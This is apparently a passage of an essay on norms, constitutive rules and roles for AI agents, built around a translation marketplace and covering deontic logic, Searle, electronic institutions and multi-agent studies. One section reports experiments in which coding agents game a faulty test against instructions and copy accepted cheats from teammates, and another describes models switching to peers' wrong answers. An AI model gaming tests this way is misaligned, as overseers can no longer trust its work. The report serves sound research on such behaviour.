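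The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, which presents the same puzzle with a broken promise and an apology, explains why quick repairs such as giving up the axiom fail. In this family of logics, a single conflict of duties makes everything obligatory, so S would be obliged to delete B's whole catalogue. The logic would also still imply O(d ∧ n), that S ought to both deliver on time and give notice that it is late.

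Rewriting the rules doesn't help much either. If the second becomes d → O¬n, it follows from S being late, because in this logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. If the third becomes O(¬d → n), it follows from the duty to deliver on time and no longer obliges a late supplier to do anything.

Carmo and Jones distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, S ought to deliver on time and send no notice, but once it can no longer deliver on time, it actually ought to send one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" seems to mean the same in both cases and that the two duties apply at different times. This view is simpler for late deliveries. S has a duty to deliver until midnight on Friday and a duty to send a notice afterwards. Singh's notation represents S's promise of a $50 credit in much the same way.

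Some such pairs of duties apply at the same time, however. Suppose a supplier must not keep a customer's texts, but must encrypt them if it does. If it keeps them for a month, it has both duties all month. Software that replaced the first duty with the second would treat encryption as permission to keep the texts.

Fines can also make it unclear whether an act is forbidden. Alechina and colleagues ask whether a ban on crossing red lights conflicts with a rule under which paying a fine makes up for crossing one. Likewise, if a supplier can settle any late delivery for $50, the marketplace should state whether lateness is still forbidden or is allowed for a $50 fee. An agent instructed to maximise profit may well assume it is allowed.

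### Having a norm and merely matching it

An agent might delete every text within a day only because its disk is small. It would comply with the deletion rule, but the rule would not be why it deleted the texts.

It was fairly easy to tell the difference in agents designed before language models, because the programmer wrote the norm into the agent as a formula, and one could check whether the agent used it in choosing what to do. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, object that such agents usually need to know the norms beforehand, which is unrealistic where norms change. They propose getting norms from a language model instead. In their example, a child under three asks a robot called Rosie for a large pair of scissors. Rosie uses its model to check whether fetching them would break a norm, then offers to ask the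 child's mother about safety scissors.

A model can state such norms because people have often written about them. Its training data is less likely to include one marketplace's 24-hour deadline, which is why Savarimuthu and colleagues also want agents to learn norms by observing sanctions. An agent that can state a norm may still not comply with it. The agents in ContractSim often broke their contracts even though they had the contracts in front of them.

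*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that researchers shouldn't start by looking inside the agent. Researchers who build norms into agents study only what they put in. Those who test agents for human abilities, such as understanding what others believe, may miss norms that machines maintain in some other way. Anagnou and Salge adapt a definition that Westra and colleagues developed for animals, and look for three things in the behaviour of a group.

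The first is a regularity: members of the group come to behave alike. The second is social maintenance: members keep the regularity going by how they react to one another. Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same pool simply because there is no other, which is a regularity without social maintenance. Social maintenance requires that agents can affect each other, that each acts as if something is at stake for it, and that others can improve or threaten whatever is at stake. The third is that a similar group could have settled on something else. High-speed trading firms don't meet this condition, because they push one another to become faster in every such market. Crop-sharing terms in India do meet it. In a survey of over 300 villages, nearly all landowners and labourers within a village divided the crop on the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar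 soil and rainfall.

Suppose most supplier agents on the marketplace start sending buyers a progress report on Wednesdays. To find out whether this is a norm, a researcher would first check whether the suppliers' behavior had become more alike. She would then remove the ratings and repeat orders that buyers can use to reward a report. If the reports continued, and buyers had never rewarded them, the suppliers' models might have picked up the habit in training. Finally, she would rerun the market many times to see whether suppliers sometimes settled on Mondays, or on sending no reports.

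Training can create an incentive to conform as well as the habit of conforming. Anagnou and Salge discuss experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which models read that several other participants had given the same wrong answer to a question the models could answer correctly alone. The models often switched to the wrong answer, although nobody had offered them anything for agreeing. Training models to follow instructions reduced this conformity sharply in Gemma-2 and Llama-3 but only slightly in two other models that had conformed little to begin with. Anagnou and Salge don't yet consider this conformity a norm, because the other participants were lines of text that couldn't react to the model's answer.

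One advantage of this approach is that researchers can apply it without settling what goes on inside a language model. But the third test seems too strict. Every marketplace that survives might end up punishing suppliers that take money and deliver nothing, and the definition would then not count this practice as a norm, even though it is a clear example of one. The first test also separates norms from the marketplace's written rules. If no supplier deletes anything, there is no regularity, but S is still obliged under the rules to delete B's texts.

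### Learning which rules a group enforces

A newcomer to a group often has to work out its norms from how members react. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a small language model, Gemma-3 4B, as the newcomer in a debate with two other agents about difficult exam questions. The other agents had a rule, such as including a smiley face or beginning every message with the invented word "gramblix". The study used 48 of these rules, all arbitrary so that the newcomer couldn't know them from training. If the newcomer's message broke the rule, the others answered only "No response." If it complied, they shared their reasoning, which would help it answer correctly.

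The newcomer could watch many early exchanges before it had to join in. With only a memory of its last ten debates, it mostly failed to learn the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. A version with Claude Sonnet did little better at following rules. This may be partly because the instructions encouraged the newcomer to restart a stalled discussion but didn't mention that the group might have rules.

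Wynn and colleagues then added a second step, in which a language model edited the newcomer's message before it went out. They tried four designs.

| Design | How it edits the message | Uses refused messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Makes it consistent with the members' own messages | No |
| Infer and edit | States the group's rule, then applies it | No |
| Theory of mind | Estimates what each member believes and expects | Yes |
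| Contrastive | Compares the members' messages with refused ones | Yes |

The added step helped a great deal, and the simplest design, direct edit, did best, following the rule about 61% of the time. Results also varied by editing model, with Gemma 4 31B averaging 69% and GPT-5 nano and Qwen3 8B about 35%. Small differences in a rule had odd effects. With direct edit, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to begin messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same rule with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

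The researchers next gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. For example, if the rule was to include a lightning symbol, one member might also use stars. The combinations of model and design that followed the real rule best also copied irrelevant habits the most. One theory-of-mind agent correctly identified the lightning symbol but decided that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The two designs that used refusals copied these habits somewhat less.

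The researchers also tested habits that used up much of a message, by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members habits such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but these agents mostly kept copying and ran out of room for the rule and the answer. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

Some of the copying isn't surprising, because the direct-edit prompt was an instruction to match the patterns in the members' messages, which include their habits. The results for the contrastive design are more informative, because its prompt was an instruction to find the smallest rule that would explain the refusals. But even with this design, the newcomer has to leave out the stars once and still get an answer to learn that they are optional. If it puts every symbol in every message, it will get answers without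 finding out which symbol was necessary.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

An agent that copies whatever its colleagues do may also copy their violations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

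Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code. An automatic check marked each piece of code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. After a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

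A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Differences in training may explain this, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

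Changes to the team's setup had mixed results:

- **Reversing the acceptance.** A line stating that an audit had reversed the decision cut copying from 96% to 68%.
- **Using a reviewer.** An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.
- **Posting warnings.** With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One honest teammate's warning in the chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

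A marketplace that wants to discourage cheating should therefore warn suppliers before its software accepts a bad delivery. It might also hide rejected work, although Vaid didn't test this.

### A new norm, or imitation?

Vaid compares these agents to people who break a rule after seeing others break it with approval, and concludes that the group's norm came from the automatic check. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted, so they were responding to the label as well as learning from the cheat how to pass the test. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned the acceptance as a reason to copy.

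But the approval came from a test program, not from the group. When the cheater recommended the cheat in the team chat, about as many agents cheated, 53 of 84 compared with 54 before. Teammates also had no way to penalise an agent for staying honest. The only clear social pressure came from the warnings, which supported the written rule. By Anagnou and Salge's criteria, the agents showed a regularity but did not socially maintain it.

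The cheating also didn't last as a norm would be expected to. In one experiment, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% without an earlier cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Cheating spread from one planted cheater to 30% of agents within four rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

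So the agents seem to have imitated a method that worked, more readily when it looked as if the rule against it wouldn't be enforced. The marketplace can still lose as much when agents imitate a method as when they follow a norm.

Language-model agents have formed something closer to a norm in the naming game. Anagnou and Salge describe a version by Ashery and colleagues in which 24 agents met in random pairs and each chose one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five meetings and didn't know they belonged to a larger group, but the group settled on one name, which varied between runs. Here agents did maintain the convention, because an agent that used a different name lost points, and so did its partner. Anagnou and Salge count it as a norm, though they note that the experimenters gave the agents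 a stake by telling them to collect points.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that the word a group of agents settles on depends on the group's size. They measured how often four models chose each of two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate much larger groups. Groups sometimes reversed their members' initial preferences. For example, a single Llama agent preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

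Anagnou and Salge accept that in such large groups the convention no longer counts as a norm, because no other outcome ever occurs. This is another awkward result for their third test, because an agent that uses the wrong word loses 50 points in a group of any size.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly a majority influences each agent's opinion in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the models' built-in preference for one opinion tended to weaken. In Flint and colleagues' study, by contrast, the models' shared tendencies determined the result in large groups. The tasks differ, so it is hard to predict whether agents on a big marketplace would follow an early majority or the tendencies they acquired in training.

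A convention may not settle what an agent owes. Suppose supplier agents in a marketplace come to read "by Friday" as midnight in the buyer's time zone. One supplier, S, then has a good reason to read it the same way, because buyers will expect their files by then. But if S delivers an hour after the buyer's midnight, when it is still Friday where S's company is, the other suppliers' habit doesn't by itself make S late under the marketplace's rules or require S to send a notice.

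## Constitutive rules and who must accept them

S can be late only if the marketplace has a rule that a delivery after the buyer's midnight counts as late. The rule about deleting texts is different, because S could delete a customer's texts even if no marketplace had ever asked it to. But S couldn't win an auction, accept an order or become a certified reviewer without a rule defining what counts as doing so.

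### Rules that create what they govern

John Searle built a theory of institutions on the difference between regulative and constitutive rules. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, calls a rule regulative if it governs behaviour that could exist without it. For example, people could drive on the right without a law that told them to. A constitutive rule has the form "X counts as Y in context C" and makes Y possible. In chess, certain positions count as checkmate, and without the rules there would be no checkmate, only pieces on a board. An institutional fact is a fact that depends on a constitutive rule in this way.

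The line between regulative and constitutive rules isn't perfectly sharp, because even a speed limit creates a new possibility, speeding. Roversi defends the idea of constitutive rules but doesn't think they need the "counts as" form. Searle's contrast is clearer in the results, since a sale makes the buyer an owner but driving on the right gives nobody a new status.

Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, uses the example of a wall to explain where a status comes from. A community builds a wall around its houses, and the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. Over the years it crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over. If people still treat the line as a boundary they mustn't cross, it continues to keep them out, but only because they accept that it has that status.

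The acceptance has to be collective. Searle calls this *collective intentionality*, which covers beliefs, desires and intentions that people hold as "we" and not just as "I". For example, a violinist plays her part as a contribution to the orchestra's performance of the symphony. A group that accepts a status in this way also accepts the rights and duties that go with it. These give people reasons to act regardless of what they want, so a neighbour who wants to take a short cut across the stones still has a reason not to.

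### How a message becomes an order

Constitutive rules can build on one another. In Searle's example, making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, and making the promise counts as entering a contract. Similar steps apply to B's message to S on Monday.

| What happens | What it counts as | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| B's account sends a signed text, "Accept offer 318" | An acceptance by B | The marketplace's message format |
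| B accepts an offer that is still open | An order for 1,000 descriptions at $200 | The marketplace's terms |
| One company's agent places an order with another's | A contract between the two companies | Contract law |

Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. If the offer expired on Sunday, B has sent an acceptance but there is no order. If S dropped two zeros from the price and B knew it, there may be an order on the marketplace's books but no contract that a court would enforce.

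If every step succeeds, the retailer has a right to the descriptions and the translation company has a duty to supply them, even if it would rather take the $300 job on Wednesday. The duty lasts overnight, while nobody at either company is thinking about it. Searle says it can last only because people have represented it in language, since nothing in the physical world marks it.

### A valid bid and the same message without effect

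In 1996 the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot made "counts as" precise enough for software. They write E<sub>x</sub>A for "agent x brings it about that A", and

E<sub>x</sub>A ⇒<sub>m</sub> E<sub>x</sub>B

for "in institution m, x's bringing about A counts as x's bringing about B". If this holds for a particular agent, the agent has the institutional power to bring about B by doing A. In a later version of the logic, A makes it *official in m* that B, and not simply true that B. The same message can therefore be an order in one marketplace and mean nothing in another.

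Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, use this idea to describe groups of agents whose internal workings are hidden. They distinguish institutional power from permission and from the physical ability to act. Suppose the retailer auctions a translation job, the lowest bid wins, and the lowest so far is $200. Only registered suppliers have the power to bid, and nobody is permitted to bid twice in a row.

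| Event | Power to bid? | Permission to bid? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, which isn't registered, sends "Bid $190" | No | No | The price stays at $200 |
| S, which is registered, sends "Bid $190" | Yes | Yes | The price falls to $190 |
| S immediately sends "Bid $180" | Yes | No | The price falls to $180, and the marketplace fines S's side |

T and S send the same words, and the server receives both messages. Artikis and colleagues call a bid valid if the sender had the power to make it at that moment, so S's bids are valid and T's is not. S's second bid is valid but forbidden. If S's connection had failed, S would have had the power and permission to bid but not the ability.

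The marketplace can respond to a forbidden bid by fining the bidder or blocking the message. These distinctions add a third option, which is to change the definition of a valid bid so that a second bid in a row has no effect.

Software also has to record how long an institutional fact lasts. Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Formal Specification of Artificial Institutions Using the Event Calculus*, use a logic of events and their effects, which includes the rule

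Happens(e, t) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t) → HoldsAt(f, t + 1).

If an event of a kind that starts a fact happens, that fact is true at the next moment. Another rule normally keeps the fact true until some event ends it. If B's acceptance at noon creates an order, the order still exists at 3 a.m., and the program doesn't check whether anyone accepts it at that hour.

An agent may know what counts as a payment without knowing what the payment is for. In *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021) imagine an agent programmed to get books by paying for them. It works in a bookshop but fails in a library, where no action counts as payment. They propose that institutions publish the purpose that each status serves, such as having a book, so that agents from different programmers can find the right action. They support this only with worked examples.

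Rules can also give agents the power to change rules. In *Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a government's vote can count as changing the law. Similarly, a notice from the marketplace's operator could count as changing the auction rules, and the operator could give an agent the power to issue such notices. In Searle's theory, the operator's own power ultimately comes from what a community accepts.

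### Could agents found an institution?

This suggests an argument that AI agents can use institutions but can't create them from nothing:

1. Institutional facts exist only if a community collectively accepts them, or accepts the rules that produce them.
2. Collective acceptance requires shared intentionality, that is, attitudes that the members hold as "we".
3. AI agents have no shared intentionality.
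4. Therefore, AI agents can't create institutional facts by themselves.

The conclusion would mean that a thousand agents could not start a currency or a system of ownership that only they recognised. It would not make S's bids invalid, since people run the marketplace and accept its rules.

Searle's own views give the claim about AI agents mixed support. He thinks that many animals, including wolves that hunt as a pack, have collective intentionality but lack language. His dog can see a man carry a ball across a line, but can't see a touchdown, because it has no way to represent one. Language models, by contrast, can describe touchdowns, orders and currencies at length, but it is unclear whether a group of them ever has collective intentionality. Searle would probably say it doesn't, since he regards collective intentionality as a biological phenomenon and holds that institutional facts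 depend on conscious agents. But he also says he would have no objection if some apes turned out to have rights and duties among themselves.

Epstein (2018), in *Social Ontology*, describes a less demanding view, Michael Bratman's, on which a shared intention consists of the intentions and knowledge of the individuals involved. On this view, S and T could share an intention to translate 1,000 descriptions if each intended that they do it together and each knew this about the other. One could look for signs of this by giving each of them half the job and then slowing T down. If S took over some of T's share, or adopted T's product names so that the halves matched, that would be consistent with a shared intention, but S might also just be following an instruction to finish the whole job. If S has no intentions of its own, as some sceptics about promising hold, it cannot share one with T.

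One can also doubt that acceptance requires shared intentionality. *Evolutionarily Primitive Social Entities* (2026) argues that Searle's requirements for collective intentionality are too demanding to explain the social life of creatures without language. But it doesn't address how groups assign statuses, so it does little to explain currencies. Economists and philosophers who start from game theory have a more direct reply.

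### Rules in equilibrium

*Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) argues that an institution is a set of rules that people have reason to follow as long as others do. Its main example is a piece of land that two people could use. The table shows what one of them gets.

| One person's choice | If the other uses the land | If the other stays off |
|---|---|---|
| Use the land | 0 | 2 |
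| Stay off | 1 | 1 |

If both use the land, they fight and get nothing. If both stay off, they get 1 each and waste the land. Each would like to be the only user, but the table doesn't determine who that should be. They can solve this with a signal both can see, such as who got there first. If the first to arrive uses the land and the other stays off, neither can do better by acting differently. Someone who arrives first half the time gets an average of 1.5.

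Supplier agents could treat unclaimed jobs in the same way. If each leaves a job alone once another has marked it, they avoid duplicating work, and none needs an attitude that it holds as "we". Hindriks and Guala use "collective acceptance" for whatever mental states an institution needs, which may be no more than preferences and expectations that everyone knows about. *A friendly remark on the article by Hindriks and Guala* (2015) likewise describes collective intentionality as shared beliefs. Beliefs and preferences are a weaker requirement than Searle's, though a sceptic could still deny that AI agents have them in the full sense.

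Hindriks and Guala argue that stable behaviour alone is not enough for an institution. Males of the butterfly *Pararge aegeria* compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and the one that arrived first nearly always keeps the patch after a brief fight. This pattern has the same structure as the rule about land, but the butterflies can't switch to another rule, whereas people can represent their rules in symbols and invent new ones. Language-model agents seem closer to people. They can write a rule down, and in the naming game, groups of agents settled on different names in different runs.

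On this account, constitutive rules are convenient shorthand. The rule "whoever occupies land first has the right to use it" can be split into "whoever occupies land first owns it" and "whoever owns land has the right to use it". The word "owns" saves effort when many rules refer to the same status, but people would behave the same without it.

Searle replied that Hindriks and Guala had assumed the property right they were trying to explain. Their game contains only instructions, such as "use the land if you arrived first", and no set of instructions about who uses what implies that anyone has a right. An owner has a right to her land but is under no instruction to use it. Searle makes the same point about promises. He has reason to drive on the right-hand side of the road because everyone else does, but his duty to keep a promise doesn't depend on whether other people keep theirs.

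He is right that a pattern of behaviour isn't yet a right. The fact that T never takes a job S has marked doesn't mean that S could complain if T did. But agents' expectations can include what happens after a violation. Suppose they expect that an agent that takes a marked job will have to hand over the payment, that only the agent that marked the job can waive this, and that others will refuse to work with an agent that doesn't pay. S then has something very much like a right. The game can't show that T *ought* to pay, but a buyer that only wants its job done once may not care about that.

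The two accounts also differ over rules that nobody follows. Hindriks and Guala mention a French law from 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. Ten ministers proposed to repeal it in 2010, long after anyone had tried to enforce it. An account based on behaviour implies that the institution no longer existed by then. This conclusion is hard for Binmore (2015) to avoid, because in *Institutions, rules and equilibria* he thinks equilibrium is the fundamental notion. In *Institutions and their strength*, Hindriks calls an institution weak when people's behaviour departs from the rule. His description suits the marketplace better, since a deletion rule that few suppliers follow is weak but still in force.

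### Records in place of recognition

The philosopher Maurizio Ferraris thinks that institutional facts depend on records, not on collective acceptance. In his theory, a social object is an act that involves at least two people and has left a record, whether on paper, in a computer file or in someone's memory.

Forgione (2024), in *Language and deontology in social ontology*, discusses Ferraris's example of a wedding where everyone present has Alzheimer's disease and has forgotten the ceremony by the next morning. Ferraris says that if someone finds the marriage certificate after the couple have died, it will show that they had been married without knowing it. Forgione objects that they became husband and wife because of what they said and the effect such words have in a community that has marriage, and that they would have been married even if nobody had written anything down.

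Records can also be wrong, which is hard to explain if the record *is* the debt. Suppose a software fault changes B's debt from $200 to $2,000 in the marketplace's database. The retailer would say that the database is wrong and it still owes $200. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange with Searle, the philosopher Barry Smith asked whether a blip on a computer disk really counts as money or only represents it. Searle later agreed that it only represents money, just as the notation in blindfold chess represents pieces that needn't exist. A marketplace could adopt a rule that its ledger is always final, so that the retailer really would owe $2,000. But the ledger's authority would then come from that rule, which someone would have to accept.

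Records matter more for what a status allows people to do than for whether the status exists. Searle cites the economist Hernando de Soto on families in poor countries who have no deeds to the land they live on, though their neighbours recognise it as theirs. They can't borrow against the land because banks require proof of ownership. Similarly, an AI agent that all its customers trust may be unable to use that reputation in a marketplace that has no record of it.

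Kőszeghy (2024), in *Mindless Scrolls*, argues that data and code can now partly take the place of recognition. Algorithms sort people into classes that affect which loans, jobs or advertisements they get, and these classes need not depend on collective recognition. A marketplace's ranking program might put S in a class of suppliers that tend to be late and show S to fewer buyers, even if no employee knew the class existed.

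This is a good objection to the view that *all* social facts need recognition. It is weaker against the claim about institutional facts, because belonging to the class doesn't oblige S to do anything or give anyone a claim on S. Searle makes the same distinction for people. He says that being a nerd isn't normally an institutional fact, though one of his students told him that it had been at the student's school, where everyone expected the class nerd to help with homework.

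### Acceptance that people lend to agents

In practice, agents rarely need to create an institution themselves. Searle points out that a particular dollar bill is money because people accept a general rule about such bills, so nobody has to think about each one. In the same way, if the retailer and the translation company accept the marketplace's terms, every order that B and S place under those terms is a real order, even if no person ever sees it. Fornara and Colombetti describe artificial institutions as digital counterparts or extensions of human ones. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) similarly holds that agents form a society only under rules set by the system that hosts them. It excludes agents that meet on the open internet through improvised channels, with no common rules or way to settle disputes, however often they interact.

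This reply doesn't dispute the argument's conclusion, but it makes the conclusion less important. It explains why S can have duties that it doesn't understand, and it fits how the law treats contracts between machines. But human acceptance extends only to arrangements that the rules cover. Suppose S and T begin to trade favours. T checks S's French, and S then "owes" T a check of its German. If the marketplace's terms let agents make such arrangements, the favour is a debt under those terms, even though nobody at either company knows about the favours. If the terms allow only orders in dollars, the favour has no official status, and T has to rely on S's wish to keep trading.

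### Tokens on a forgotten network

Suppose a company connects a few hundred agents in a closed data centre and lets them organise their own work. The agents start paying each other for computing time in tokens, which they record in a ledger. The company then fails, everyone who knew about the network forgets it, and the machines keep running. Years later, the agents still work for tokens and stop dealing with any agent that takes tokens and does nothing in return. Agent G has accepted ten tokens from agent H for an hour of computing time. The theories disagree about whether G owes H the hour.

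| Theory | Does G owe H the hour? | Evidence that would help its case |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's collective acceptance | No, unless the agents themselves accept the tokens as a "we" and recognise duties | Agents honour debts when they would gain by not doing so |
| Rules in equilibrium | Yes, in the sense that an institution requires G to deliver | Agents agree on a new means of payment when the old one fails |
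| Ferraris's records | Doubtful, because the record is of an act between agents, not people | Debts last as long as some record of them does, and no longer |
| Human acceptance of the platform | No, unless the company's permission outlasts its memory | The company's terms let agents create a means of payment |

Searle's position is more complicated than the table suggests, because he says that a duty can outlast everyone's thoughts about how it began. But people who are asleep can be woken and reminded of what they owe, while nobody can remind the former staff of a network they no longer know about. According to Epstein, Searle makes institutional facts depend on a community's attitudes at the time and on a background left by history. Other theories give history a larger role, since nobody is president of the United States without an earlier election. If history can be enough, the company's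 original permission might still be in force, just as a fact in the event calculus continues to hold until an event ends it.

*Just What is Social Ontology?* also ties social things to communities of beings that believe, desire and intend, but allows for some delay before they disappear. If people stopped marrying, marriage could remain in law for a time, and would vanish once nobody was qualified to perform a wedding. By that standard, the tokens might have lasted as long as someone could still have logged in to run the network. After that, they would last only if the agents themselves counted as a community with such attitudes.

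An experimenter who found the network could test the equilibrium account by making the ledger too slow to use. If the agents then agreed to keep accounts in pairs, or to pay in stored data, they would be doing something the butterflies can't. If they kept sending tokens that never arrived, their trade would look more like a fixed habit. Neither result would show whether G has a duty to H. Searle could accept that the agents are inventive and still say they only behave as if they had money.

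The experimenter could test for something closer to a duty by having H leave the network permanently and telling G that no other agent will ever learn whether it delivered the hour. G would then have nothing to gain by delivering. Delivering anyway would be some evidence that G treats the debt as a reason in itself, though it might instead have learned in training to finish whatever it starts. A second trial in which H cancels the debt before leaving would help distinguish these two explanations.

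## Institutional roles

If G owes H a debt, it comes from a single exchange. S's duties as a certified reviewer on the translation marketplace come from its position, so T would take them on if it replaced S. Whoever holds the position must check each translation within a day, may read the customer's original texts, and can approve a translation so that the marketplace pays the supplier.

A role combines duties, permissions and powers like these, and it can be described without naming anyone who fills it. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) describes football this way, listing roles such as goalkeeper and referee, what each must do, and how many agents can hold it. A separate list assigns agents to the roles and objects to the equipment, so robots can play under the same rules as children who use two trees as goalposts. An agent joins or leaves when its entry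 on the second list changes.

### Tasks, skills and personas

A task, such as checking 1,000 descriptions, ends when the work is done, but the reviewer's role continues even when there is nothing to review. A role also differs from a skill. S may judge French better than any certified reviewer, but its opinion doesn't trigger payment unless it holds the reviewer's role.

A persona is a description in a prompt, such as "You are a meticulous reviewer with twenty years' experience". It may change how a model writes, but it gives the model no power. Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, argue that personas are still the best starting point for social agents, because a bare label like "caregiver" doesn't tell a model how to weigh conflicting demands. They accept that a persona also needs norms, commitments and institutional roles. The institutional role matters more to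 a supplier awaiting payment, because a reviewer in that role can approve the work even without a personality.

Four tests help to tell whether an agent holds a role or only has a persona.

| Test | A certified reviewer | An agent told "You are a reviewer" |
|---|---|---|
| Do its acts have effects that the same acts by others lack? | Its approval releases the payment | Its approval is an opinion |
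| Can another agent replace it without ending the role? | T takes over S's queue and duties | There is nothing to take over |
| Can someone call it to account? | The marketplace can demand reasons for an approval | Nobody is entitled to an answer |
| Can it exceed its powers? | Its approval of a Japanese text is void if its certificate covers only French | It has no powers to exceed |

The last test treats the possibility of a mistake as evidence of where S's power comes from. If S's approval is void even if S reads Japanese perfectly well, its power must come from its position and not from its ability.

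### The fish market

Electronic institutions are software in which agents can deal with each other only through roles. The standard example is a Mediterranean fish market, which d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues describe in detail in *Communicating Open Systems*. An auctioneer calls out falling prices for each lot of fish until a buyer bids. If two buyers bid at the same price, neither gets the fish, and the auctioneer starts again at a higher price.

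The software needs a shared message language, so that "bid" means the same thing in programs by different makers. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, by Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, defines this language in the same part of the design as the roles and the relations between them. Only the institution's own staff agents can fill some roles, and the designer can declare two roles incompatible. In the paper's example market, buyers and sellers both submit offers, and no trader can also be the manager that matches the offers.

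Each activity, such as registration, the auction or payment, is a *scene* with a script. In the auction scene, buyers may bid after the auctioneer's opening line, and the auctioneer may close the round after five seconds of silence. The script refers only to roles, so it works for any agents that fill them. It also sets how many agents can fill each role, for instance between 3 and 20 bidders, and when each may enter or leave.

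Agents move between scenes through *transitions*, where they can wait for one another and change roles. A transition can have conditions, such as requiring buyers to register before they can reach the auction.

Each agent's governor, a program that stands between it and the other agents, blocks anything the script doesn't allow. In a run that Arcos and colleagues show, a buyer asked for zero units at €18 and its governor reported that the request had failed. The governor would also block a buyer's announcement of "Sold to me".

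The auctioneer in such a market holds a role. When it says "sold", ownership of the fish changes, another staff agent could replace it, and a log records every message for anyone who wants to question what it did. It can attempt acts outside its role, but the governor stops them. d'Inverno and colleagues add that acts still have consequences even if the agent forgets them, so a buyer that lost its memory after the auction would still have to pay.

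### Duties that an agent can neglect

A governor can't make a reviewer do its work, so other models describe what a role requires without assuming that its holder will comply. The best known are Moise and OperA. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur et al., 2026) compares them with today's role prompts.

An extended version, Moise+, describes an organisation in three parts. For the marketplace, the structural part would define the supplier and reviewer roles. The functional part would divide a job into translating, checking and delivering, and the deontic part would require reviewers to do the checking. In OperA, an agent takes on a role through an explicit "social contract". S's contract could specify that it will review only French texts, and what happens if it falls behind.

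In both models, S could accept the role and leave its queue untouched, and the organisation would have a description of what S had failed to do. Software built on a model can be stricter than the model itself. Tomic and colleagues report that agents could not violate norms in S-Moise+, a system based on Moise. Making violations impossible is a sensible way to control who may approve a translation.

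The models also differ on whether an agent can hold more than one role at once. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) describes organisations in which agents hold several, while Tomic and colleagues allow each agent only one. Limiting agents to one role would rule out conflicts of interest, but it would also prevent S from both supplying translations and reviewing other suppliers' work.

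### Planners, reviewers and managers

Teams of language-model agents have many job titles, but Dignum and Dignum list norms, institutions and roles among the things that current agent systems don't model. Boer and Sileno (2026) argue in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that the software that coordinates agents still distributes powers, duties and opportunities to contest decisions. An experiment by Yang, Thakur and colleagues supports both views.

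In one experiment, three agents worked on mathematics problems. A Planner broke each problem down, an Executor solved it, and a Reviewer decided whether to submit the answer to an evaluator that had the solution. After a wrong answer, the evaluator sent back a hint. The team had six attempts, but it got feedback only on answers the Reviewer approved. A second team had the same structure but no role instructions.

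The role instructions divided the work among the three agents. With them, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first attempts, depending on the model, compared with 85% to 98% without them. Dividing the work did not make the first submitted answer more accurate. When that answer was wrong, the team with roles did worse. With gemma-4, it went on to find the right answer in 22% of cases, compared with 61% for the team without roles.

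The Reviewer seems to have reduced its team's recovery from wrong first answers mainly by withholding answers. In runs that began with a wrong answer, its team submitted 1.27 answers on average, compared with 3.20 for the other team. When the researchers kept the role instructions but submitted every answer regardless, recovery rose from 20% to 61% on a sample of 400 problems. Checks were free in these runs, and a strict reviewer would compare better if each check cost money.

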